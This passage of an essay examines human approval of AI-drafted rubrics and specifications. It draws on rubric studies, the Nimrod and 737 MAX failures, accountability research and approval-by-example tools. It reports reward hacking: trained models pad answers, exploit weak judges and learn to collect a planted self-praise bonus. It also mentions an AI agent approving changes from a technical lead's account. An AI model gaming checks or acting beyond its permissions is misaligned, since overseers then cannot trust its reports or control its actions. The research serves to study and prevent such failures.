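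When Gunjal and colleagues did measure learning, they found almost no difference between physicians' rubrics and rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. They trained the same small model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% after training with the physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics made without them. The human contribution may therefore come partly through the reference answers, which show the drafter what a good answer contains. RubricBench's judges had no such help, because they were given only the question. However, the final test also used physicians' rubrics, so a fault that those rubrics overlook would not have lowered the score.

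Model drafts are also getting better as researchers improve the drafting procedure. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write five drafts for each task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. They then added missing criteria and removed misleading ones. To find gaps, they had a model write deliberately bad answers that the draft might not penalize. A reviewer model that had not seen the rubric listed the answers' faults, and those the rubric didn't cover became new criteria. In the fever case, an answer with an invented dose could reveal the missing criterion, if the reviewer model knew the correct dose.

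Tkachenko and colleagues then ranked answers from eight other models, once with the finished rubrics and once with experts' rubrics. Agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.43 across four benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The next best method scored 0.39, and GPT-5.1's first drafts scored 0.36. The search for bad answers produced the largest gain of any step. At 0.43, the two rankings still put many answers in a different order, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts' rubrics would agree. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the finished rubrics, and expect this to take much less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

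The experts' rubrics also had faults. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded all the chemistry tasks from one benchmark because the expert-written criteria were vague or hedged, and inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. They also found that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench do not score highly on its rubrics. Either those answers were poor or the experts' criteria required things that a good answer doesn't need.

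### Experts who write and experts who approve

None of these comparisons shows what approval achieves, because they compare human-written rubrics with rubrics that nobody reviewed. No published experiment appears to compare rubrics that experts wrote with rubrics that similar experts only approved. Sharma and colleagues had people write all their criteria because they feared that reviewers of a model's draft would anchor on it. They did not test this on rubrics, but evidence from physicians who edited GPT-4's replies to patients gives the concern some support.

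The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the same questions to three groups of experts and have one group write rubrics, one revise a model's drafts and one only approve or reject the drafts. A judge model would then use each group's rubrics to choose between pairs of answers that people had already compared. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would take about 900 pairs per group, and RubricBench already has 1,147. The researchers would also need to record how long each group took, since experts who only approve or reject drafts might cover many more questions in the same time.

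The available evidence on approval alone is an approval rate from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model read published papers and extract research goals, each with a ten-item rubric for judging research plans. Experts in machine learning approved 84% of the rubrics they saw. They judged whether the items captured necessary or essential features of a plan, so an expert could approve all ten without considering whether another was missing. The researchers also planted no defects in the rubrics, so the 84% doesn't measure how often the experts would catch one.

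In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 to train AI agents to use tools safely. To check the drafts, people revised the rubrics for 200 tasks, correcting criteria that were ambiguous, inconsistent or too permissive. The revised rubrics were generally stricter and in most cases gave agents lower scores, which suggests that GPT-5.1's drafts tended to be too lenient.

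The revisions changed the scores by an average of 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. When GPT-5.1 drafted the same rubrics five times, the scores varied by a similar amount, 0.12. The human changes were more useful than this random variation if they mostly corrected real leniency, but Loye and colleagues did not test whether training on the revised rubrics produced safer agents. They also report that scores from GPT-5.1's drafts were closer to those from the revised rubrics than scores from two other models' drafts were, partly because people had started from GPT-5.1's text. If they had started from another model's draft, that model's scores might have been the closest.

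*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) compared an automatic list of checks with one based on criteria the researchers chose themselves. On 100 product descriptions written by a model, the automatic list's nine checks caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while the researchers' four caught 73%. Both lists wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a second task, with medical transcripts, each list caught 33% of the bad outputs, though the researchers' list was shorter. These results suggest that human selection can help, but the researchers had also graded the outputs, so they probably knew more about the likely faults than an ordinary approver would.

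Approval also loses some of its value if a model rewrites the criteria afterwards. An expert who approves a concise rubric has not approved a longer version, even if the changes look like mere clarification. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their experts' criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between AI judges and human graders fell by roughly 15 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, but short examples inside the criteria raised it by one to four points.

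### Criteria that change when people see answers

The person approving a rubric usually reads it before the model has written any answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* gives a reason to think this is too early. It describes nine practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to choose criteria for a simple task, in which a model picked out well-known people and other entities from Twitter posts. The tool could suggest criteria, and the practitioners could edit them and grade the model's outputs.

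As the practitioners graded more outputs, they redefined, added or removed criteria. The researchers called this criteria drift. One practitioner who graded before choosing any criteria discovered rules that were not in the instructions to the model. Another, who had chosen criteria first, regretted it and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

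Eight of the nine participants were at first pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but at the end they rated the finished checks' agreement with their own grades at an average of only 3.8 out of 7. Some of the disappointment came from checks that implemented a sensible criterion badly. But if the researchers had asked for approval when the suggestions first appeared, almost everyone would probably have given it.

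The sample was small, at nine people, and the outputs came from GPT-3.5, which made mistakes that a current model would not. But the basic problem does not depend on the model's quality. A person who reads "states a specific dose" may picture a correct dose and not realize that the criterion allows an incorrect one until she sees an answer with a wrong dose.

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach in RubricBench, hiding all answers from annotators so that they would not tailor their criteria to a particular one. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same concern about criteria drift. When its participants reviewed outputs, they paid less attention to some of their earlier themes, possibly because the outputs had narrowed their focus. AI models also wrote criteria that reflected the outputs they were shown. It is therefore unclear how much of the drift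 comes from people discovering what they want and how much from reacting to the examples they happen to see.

To learn which criteria are useful beyond the answers that prompted them, developers could have people revise their criteria on one set of answers and then test them on another. A criterion that people added because of one odd answer would rarely matter in the second set, but a criterion against invented doses would keep catching bad answers.

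Writing a rubric may also clarify an expert's aims in a way that approving one does not. In *iRULER* (2026), people wrote rubrics and used them to revise essays. One participant said that creating his own rubric helped him work out what he wanted to evaluate and gave him "a greater sense of involvement" than a ready-made one. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay together, saying it "felt like my brain was splitting in two". These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that showing an approver answers alongside the criteria gives her more work as well as more information.

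### What training does with an omission

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes what can happen when a model trains for a long time on incomplete rubrics. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with machine-written rubrics and a fairly accurate AI judge. Three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

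Without the rubrics, the three models also rated particular qualities on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model had learned to write long answers with many claims. The rubrics rewarded this because 90.2% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. All ten points in the fever rubric are also for content. Under such a rubric, adding another medicine, warning or dose can raise an answer's score but not lower it, even if half of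 what is added is wrong.

This imbalance arises because a drafter can list the five facts that a good answer should include, but an answer can mislead in too many ways to list. Reviewers of software requirements have similar difficulty with omissions, and so do experts who write rubrics themselves. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 76.1% of the weight is for content and 22.5% is for avoiding faults. That is more balanced than the machine-written rubrics, but evaluation on HealthBench showed the same pattern of content improving while quality declined.

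The evidence has some weaknesses. The judges who preferred the original model were AI models, which may dislike long answers more than patients do. The researchers ran each training configuration once, so they could not tell how much the results vary between runs. They also did not test whether adding penalties to the rubrics would prevent the decline, so they can't be sure that the missing penalties caused it.

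Loye and colleagues come closer to testing cause and effect. Their rubrics for AI agents cover four subjects, and the researchers retrained the model leaving out one subject at a time. Without the criteria on whether the final response was safe, the agent's safety score fell by 12 points, to 72.1%, while its ability to complete tasks hardly changed. A developer who checked only whether the agent still did its job would have missed the drop in safety. Leaving out the criteria on the inputs that the agent gives to its tools raised the safety score by 6.2 points but made the agent worse at using tools correctly.

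Adding a fourth criterion, "any dose it states is correct", with a weight of 5, would repair the fever rubric, but only if the judge can identify the correct dose. The answer with the invented dose would then score 10/15, or 0.67. The accurate answer would score 13/15, or 0.87, because it states no dose and so cannot state a wrong one. An answer with the correct dose would score 1.0. Checking whether an answer states a dose is easy, but checking whether the dose is right requires medical knowledge, which may be one reason drafters write so many criteria of the easy kind.

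An approver can't catch every failure by reading the rubric, because a weak judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also reports a medical run in which GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Towards the end, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, up from 39% at the start. With the better judge in that role, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, about a third of the wrong credits came from criteria that required two things when the answer supplied only one. An approver can at least look for such criteria and split them.

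A judge may also reward something that the rubric never mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave judges a bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight tests, the model learned to collect the bonus. A model trained on HealthBench's questions scored 47.4% on the benchmark when its judge had no added bias, and 36.1%, below its score before training, when the judge rewarded self-praise. An expert who approved every line of the rubric would not have seen the problem, because the bias was in the judge.

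### Changing the rubric during training

Using only part of a rubric at a time can make it harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step but always kept at least three. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. A model should gain less from a trick that satisfies one criterion if that criterion is often removed.

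The researchers tracked training with two judges, a weaker one that set the rewards and a stronger one that did not. Without dropout, both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's kept rising, to 72%. Dropout raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones.

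Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On the scientific questions, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Dropout also cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote, and none of the fever rubric's three criteria penalises a wrong dose. Dropout would leave that rubric unchanged because it has so few criteria. In a longer rubric with the same gap, a step without the dose criterion would score the invented dose and the accurate answer equally if they tied on everything else.

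Adding criteria during training deals with omissions more directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Rezaei and colleagues in which a system compares pairs of answers during training and writes new criteria from the differences. They argue that a model develops faults as it trains that nobody could have seen in its earlier answers. If it started inventing doses halfway through, a comparison might reveal this and lead to a new criterion that penalizes it.

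A fixed rubric is easier to approve than one that gains new criteria during training, but it is also easier for the model to exploit. An expert cannot approve the new criteria before training begins. The expert could approve the procedure for writing them, or review a sample of them at intervals, but by the time of a review the model would already have trained on some of them.

People may do better to approve the parts of a rubric that apply to every question. Yang and colleagues mention a method that adds the same list of penalties for known faults to each rubric. An expert could read such a list carefully, and it would supplement the criteria specific to each question. Weights can also be shared. Loye and colleagues found that a fixed set of weights was as good as or slightly better for safety than weights a model chose for each task, with all three models they trained. Goel and colleagues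 handled one fault outside the rubric. Their model's research plans had grown much longer during training, so they penalised any plan that exceeded a strict length limit.

Developers can also stop training before the model gets worse, but they need a measure that detects the decline. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal based on how likely the model is, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it writes when it can see the rubric. With a weak judge in training, the signal levelled off or fell at about the time the stronger judges' rubric scores stopped improving. With the better judge, both the signal and the scores rose until the end of training. Yet the same three models preferred the original model's answers when they judged without the rubrics.

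## What a signature does to responsibility

Defenders of approval can accept that approvers miss many errors and still want the signature, because it makes somebody answerable for the result. If the refund tool loses money, the shop knows whom to ask. The manager knows this when she signs, so she has a reason to read carefully.

### Ratification in law

In the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another, "ratification" has a narrower meaning than in economics. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, defines it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Suppose a shop clerk with no authority to buy anything orders $40,000 worth of laptops in the shop's name. If the owner later approves the order, the shop has to pay, just as if she had told him to place it.

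An owner's approval normally binds her only if she knew what she was approving. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind someone who did not know the material facts and was unaware of that gap in her knowledge. If the clerk told the owner the bill was $4,000, she can generally refuse to pay $40,000. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, likewise requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

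An owner who says she doesn't care what the clerk ordered has chosen to approve the order without knowing what it is, and a court may hold her to it. By the same logic, a customer who knowingly signs requirements he hasn't read deserves less protection than the refund manager, who read every line and didn't know anything was missing.

The law also puts a duty on the agent. If the clerk bought the laptops from his own company, the owner's consent excuses him only if he dealt with her fairly and in good faith. He must also have disclosed every material fact that he knew, or should have known, would affect her judgment (Open Casebook, *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*).

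These rules fit specifications imperfectly, because the owner approved something the clerk had already done, while the refund manager approved a plan. Approving a plan is closer to granting what lawyers call actual authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) bases that authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and it defines agency as a relationship between persons, so an AI system is probably not a legal agent. Still, a court deciding whether someone ratified an act asks what she knew, while many organisations treat her signature as proof that she reviewed the document.

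### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed and ignited on a hot-air duct. A year earlier the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case, a document that identifies what could cause a catastrophe and how to control each danger. Like a specification, it sets the terms for judging the work, in this case whether the aircraft is safe enough to fly.

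*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, established who had read what. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary.

| Organisation | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Contractor, wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and gave the impression that the work was complete |
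| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE's reports |
| The ministry's Nimrod team | Customer, wrote the third phase | Signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully |

The two percentages overlap, because the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, H73, was both open and unclassified. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. Under agency law, such silence could undermine the customer's consent. But it excuses the ministry's team less, because the team had BAE's reports and could have checked them. Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

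Several signatures can provide less checking than they appear to, because some signers may rely on others. If three people read a document independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing a hazard, all three will miss it one time in eight. If two of them sign because they trust the third, the group will miss it half the time.

Careless reading was only part of the failure. The ministry's team later assessed the hazards that BAE had left open and rated H73 "Tolerable". The Review blames a widespread assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". A signatory who held that belief might have approved the safety case even after reading every page.

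The inquiry singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE, three in the ministry's team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. But the criticism and the apology came three years after the deaths, and the responsibilities these people already held had not made them careful enough. A single disaster can't show how often the prospect of blame has prevented others.

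### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty readings from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows selected Boeing employees to approve some of Boeing's work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans this way. At first it kept responsibility for approving two safety assessments that covered MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces what happened to those two assessments.

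| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | The FAA decides to keep the approval of the stabiliser's safety assessment |
| 30 March 2016 | Boeing's managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS act at lower speeds; its maximum movement of the stabiliser rises from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |
| Hours later | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an official who does not know about the redesign agrees |
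| December 2016 | The FAA accepts the stabiliser assessment and delegates its approval to Boeing |
| January 2017 | The FAA rejects the second assessment because it needs corrections, and delegates its approval to Boeing once they are complete |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot himself knew about the redesign when he made his request.

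An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the expanded system. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed the new version during test flights. The committee agrees that some communications mentioned the wider range. Both accounts can be true, because one official may hear about a change in a meeting while another approves a document that still describes the old design. Software teams have the same problem when they change code without updating its specification.

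Boeing had also influenced how closely the FAA would examine MCAS. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. The description was technically accurate, and Boeing points out that it also told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new.

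The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members did not endorse it. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, their leader complained that the investigation had started from its conclusion and "worked backwards from there". But the Department of Transportation's own inspector general agreed with the report on a central point. That office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

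Approval inside Boeing had a similar weakness. Michael Teal, the aircraft's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator had found the result "catastrophic". No engineers reported directly to him. He defended the aircraft by saying that the certification process had determined it was safe. His approval had not ensured that anyone gave him the material facts. It apparently had not ended his career either, since he was chief project engineer of another Boeing airliner, the 777X, at the time of the committee's report.

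### Who gets the blame

Blame can also fall on people who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. In one of the paper's examples, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators received much of the blame. A control room light had misled them, because it showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

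The refund manager could end up in the same position. The agent chose the requirements, wrote the code and tested it, but the only human name on the record is hers. If the shop only reprimands her, it may never ask why the agent didn't mention large refunds. But she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she didn't have to decide within minutes and could have asked questions or refused to sign.

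Senior people are sometimes blamed too. The Nimrod inquiry criticised two former heads of defence logistics as well as the people who handled the document. It had the time and independence to look beyond the people who signed, which a manager's superiors may not have after an ordinary software failure.

Green (2022) objects more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared what the policies expect with research on how people perform. He concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the overseers. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed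 oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it.

Green's argument adds a comparison with not using the system at all. If the shop let an AI agent work on its payments only because a manager would sign, her approval made the loss possible. His objection is weakest where people would use the system even without human approval, as many developers do when they switch off their coding agent's permission prompts.

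### When accountability makes people careful

The reply to Elish and Green is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for a decision. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed decades of psychology experiments on this. Accountability most reliably led to careful, self-critical thinking when people learned before deciding that they would have to explain how they reached their judgment to a well-informed audience whose opinion they didn't know. People tended to agree with the audience if they knew what it wanted to hear, and to defend what they had already decided if they learned only afterwards that they would have to explain themselves.

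Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared accountability for procedure with accountability for outcome in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*. People who expected to justify their procedure made better judgments in some respects, while expecting to answer only for the outcome did not help and made judgments worse in some respects.

Accountability can also reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors than those who didn't. The result may not carry over to experts. In an earlier study of professional pilots by some of the same researchers, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt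 accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

An ordinary sign-off meets few of these conditions. The refund manager knows that her boss wants the project to start. Nobody will ask how she checked the list unless something goes wrong, and then she will be defending a decision she has already made. It would be better to tell her in advance that someone from finance may ask which cases she tried and what she looked for. This would take little effort, because finance could question a few approvals chosen at random.

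Even this would help only if she could find the error by trying harder. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability reduces mistakes that come from inattention, but not mistakes that people lack the training to avoid. Accountability might have made QinetiQ's staff open the reports, but it would not teach a manager to read temporal logic, and it might or might not remind her of an unwritten custom about large refunds.

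Approvers can also become too cautious if they are blamed for bad outcomes but get no credit for good ones. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of a serious defect that would cost the shop $10,000, and otherwise earns it $3,000. Approving it gains the shop $1,700 on average (0.9 × $3,000 − 0.1 × $10,000), but a manager judged this way is better off refusing it. Refusing such drafts would raise both her catch rate and her false rejection rate.

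### Rules that require a human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output, and stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

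These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

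Article 14 requires more than a signature, because it concerns what overseers are able to do. But it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require the evidence Green wants. It also applies to oversight of a system in use, so a company could comply without anyone having checked the specification the system was built from.

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has a simpler rule for code that people write with AI help. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, which the project's guidelines forbid AI agents to add. A human contributor must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the project's licence, add the line and take full responsibility, so it is clear who answers for the code. The rule would also rule out the arrangement at the financial start-up where an AI agent approved changes from the technical lead's account.

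The kernel's sign-off certifies only that the contributor has the right to submit the code. By adding a separate line, "Reviewed-by", a named person states that they have technically reviewed the change and found it ready to include. Someone can add that line dishonestly, but it is a specific claim about what they did. QinetiQ could not truthfully have made such a claim about the Nimrod safety case, since it had read none of BAE's reports.

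## Methods that help approvers find errors

An approver who is held accountable may try harder but still not know where to look for errors. Researchers have tested several procedures that change what approvers see or do before they sign.

### Judging examples instead of prose

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a Microsoft research tool that asks people to approve examples of what a program should do. The user types a short request, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each pairing an input with an output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user answers that the output is right, that it is wrong, or that the program should never receive such an input. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer,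 then picks another test.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists. The request doesn't specify whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2] or [2, 2]. Suppose a model has written five programs, three that return [2] and two that return [2, 2].

| Test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3] | 5 | 0 | 0/5 = 0 |
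| [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2] | 2 | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

TiCoder scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger, so it asks about the second test first. A user who wants each shared element only once answers that the output is wrong, and TiCoder drops the two programs that keep duplicates. She settles the question without having to read any code or think of duplicates herself.

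Fifteen programmers from Microsoft and universities tried the method. In each of three tasks, they had to find the one correct program among five. They did one task without tests, one in which they first judged two tests, and one in which they first supplied the outputs for two tests.

| What the programmers did first | Average correctness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds |
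| Judged two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied two outputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the rise in accuracy from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and the differences in time could be due to chance. Part of the gain came from correct answers removing one or two wrong programs, but choosing from three or four programs instead of five would not by itself double accuracy.

People made more mistakes when they had to supply the outputs. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that if TiCoder had proposed 3, some people might have accepted that too. A wrong answer causes TiCoder to discard the correct program.

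The method is much better at exposing ambiguities than omissions. If every program the model wrote for the refund manager paid refunds of any size, a test with a $5,000 refund would score 0, and she would probably never see it.

A second technique that Lahiri describes, changing a correct output to a wrong one and checking whether the specification rejects it, could help with omissions. Expert reviewers had rated one formal specification for the shared-elements problem as "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but an empty result satisfies those rules even when the lists share elements. For the refund tool, someone could start with a correct $60 refund and change the amount, the card or the date. If they changed the amount to $5,000, the manager would see that her twelve requirements allow it, and might remember that staff always ask a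 supervisor. Somebody still has to choose the changes, but very large numbers, repeated requests and missing values are worth trying on almost any specification.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested approval by example with more people. Their Brown University tool, PICK, works with languages simple enough for a computer to find cases that two expressions treat differently. These include regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, such as dates, and access-control policies, which state who may do what with a document.

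With PICK, an AI model proposes several expressions of the user's request. PICK then shows the user two cases at a time, and the user accepts each case, rejects it, or marks it as unsure. One case might be a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment. PICK drops an expression once it has conflicted with two of the user's answers. If it drops them all, the user has to revise the request.

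The researchers compared this with choosing from a list of expressions. Each figure below is the share of 50 people recruited online who reached the right result.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of the letters a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct expression offered) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
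| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to financial documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to network equipment | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging cases gave better results than choosing from the list in every task, and in five of the seven tasks at least one of the two versions of case judging was significantly better. Experience did little to prevent errors among people who chose from the list. Thirteen of them said they regularly used regular expressions, and none of those 13 got both the first and third tasks right.

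The result for dates may slightly overstate how well PICK works. None of the date expressions was correct, so people succeeded by eliminating them all, and some may have done so by misjudging cases. In the access-control tasks, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every policy, even though a correct one was available. Still, ending up with no policy is usually safer than adopting one that is subtly wrong.

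PICK also allows a rough comparison between approving formulas and writing them. In two earlier studies, people trained in linear temporal logic wrote correct formulas 43% and 44% of the time across three problems. Untrained people who judged cases with PICK reached the correct formula 56% of the time. The comparison is biased towards PICK because a correct formula was always among the candidates. People who succeeded with PICK typically judged 8 to 16 cases per problem.

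The cases shown to approvers must be small enough to judge at a glance. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries because checking a query's result can mean comparing a long table with the underlying data. An approver can quickly check a refund that fits on one line, but may need several minutes to assess an answer to a medical question.

### Writing something before reading the draft

An approver can also list a few acceptance criteria or fears before she opens the draft. This can bring in subjects that the drafter did not choose. If the refund manager had written "someone claims money we don't owe them", she might have looked for a limit and found none.

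The best-known evidence for this comes from research on cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw each suggestion with an explanation immediately. The others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

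| Help | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion with forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right. The figures imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. For an approver, this would mean rejecting a few more sound drafts.

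The three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worse with the systems they liked and trusted more. A company that lets its staff choose the review screen they find most pleasant may therefore get the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that used material closer to a specification. 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed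 or changed, some did both, and some did neither.

People who identified assumptions gave more accurate feedback than those who answered "what if" questions about possible changes, but not reliably more accurate feedback than those with no prompt. The statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks instead puts the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at less than half those in the group with no prompt. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add either exercise. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them missed the most faults.

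These prompts came after people had read the plan and given a first opinion, so the experiment didn't test the effect of writing something beforehand. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing sometimes makes automation bias worse.

The case for writing down fears first thus rests mostly on the meal experiment and on what researchers know about anchoring. The method is still worth trying, since listing five fears takes about five minutes. It works only if the approver thinks of the right fear, so she could also ask a clerk and someone from finance for their lists. As with scenario-based reading, the benefit comes from having different people look for different faults.

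### A reviewer who did not write the draft

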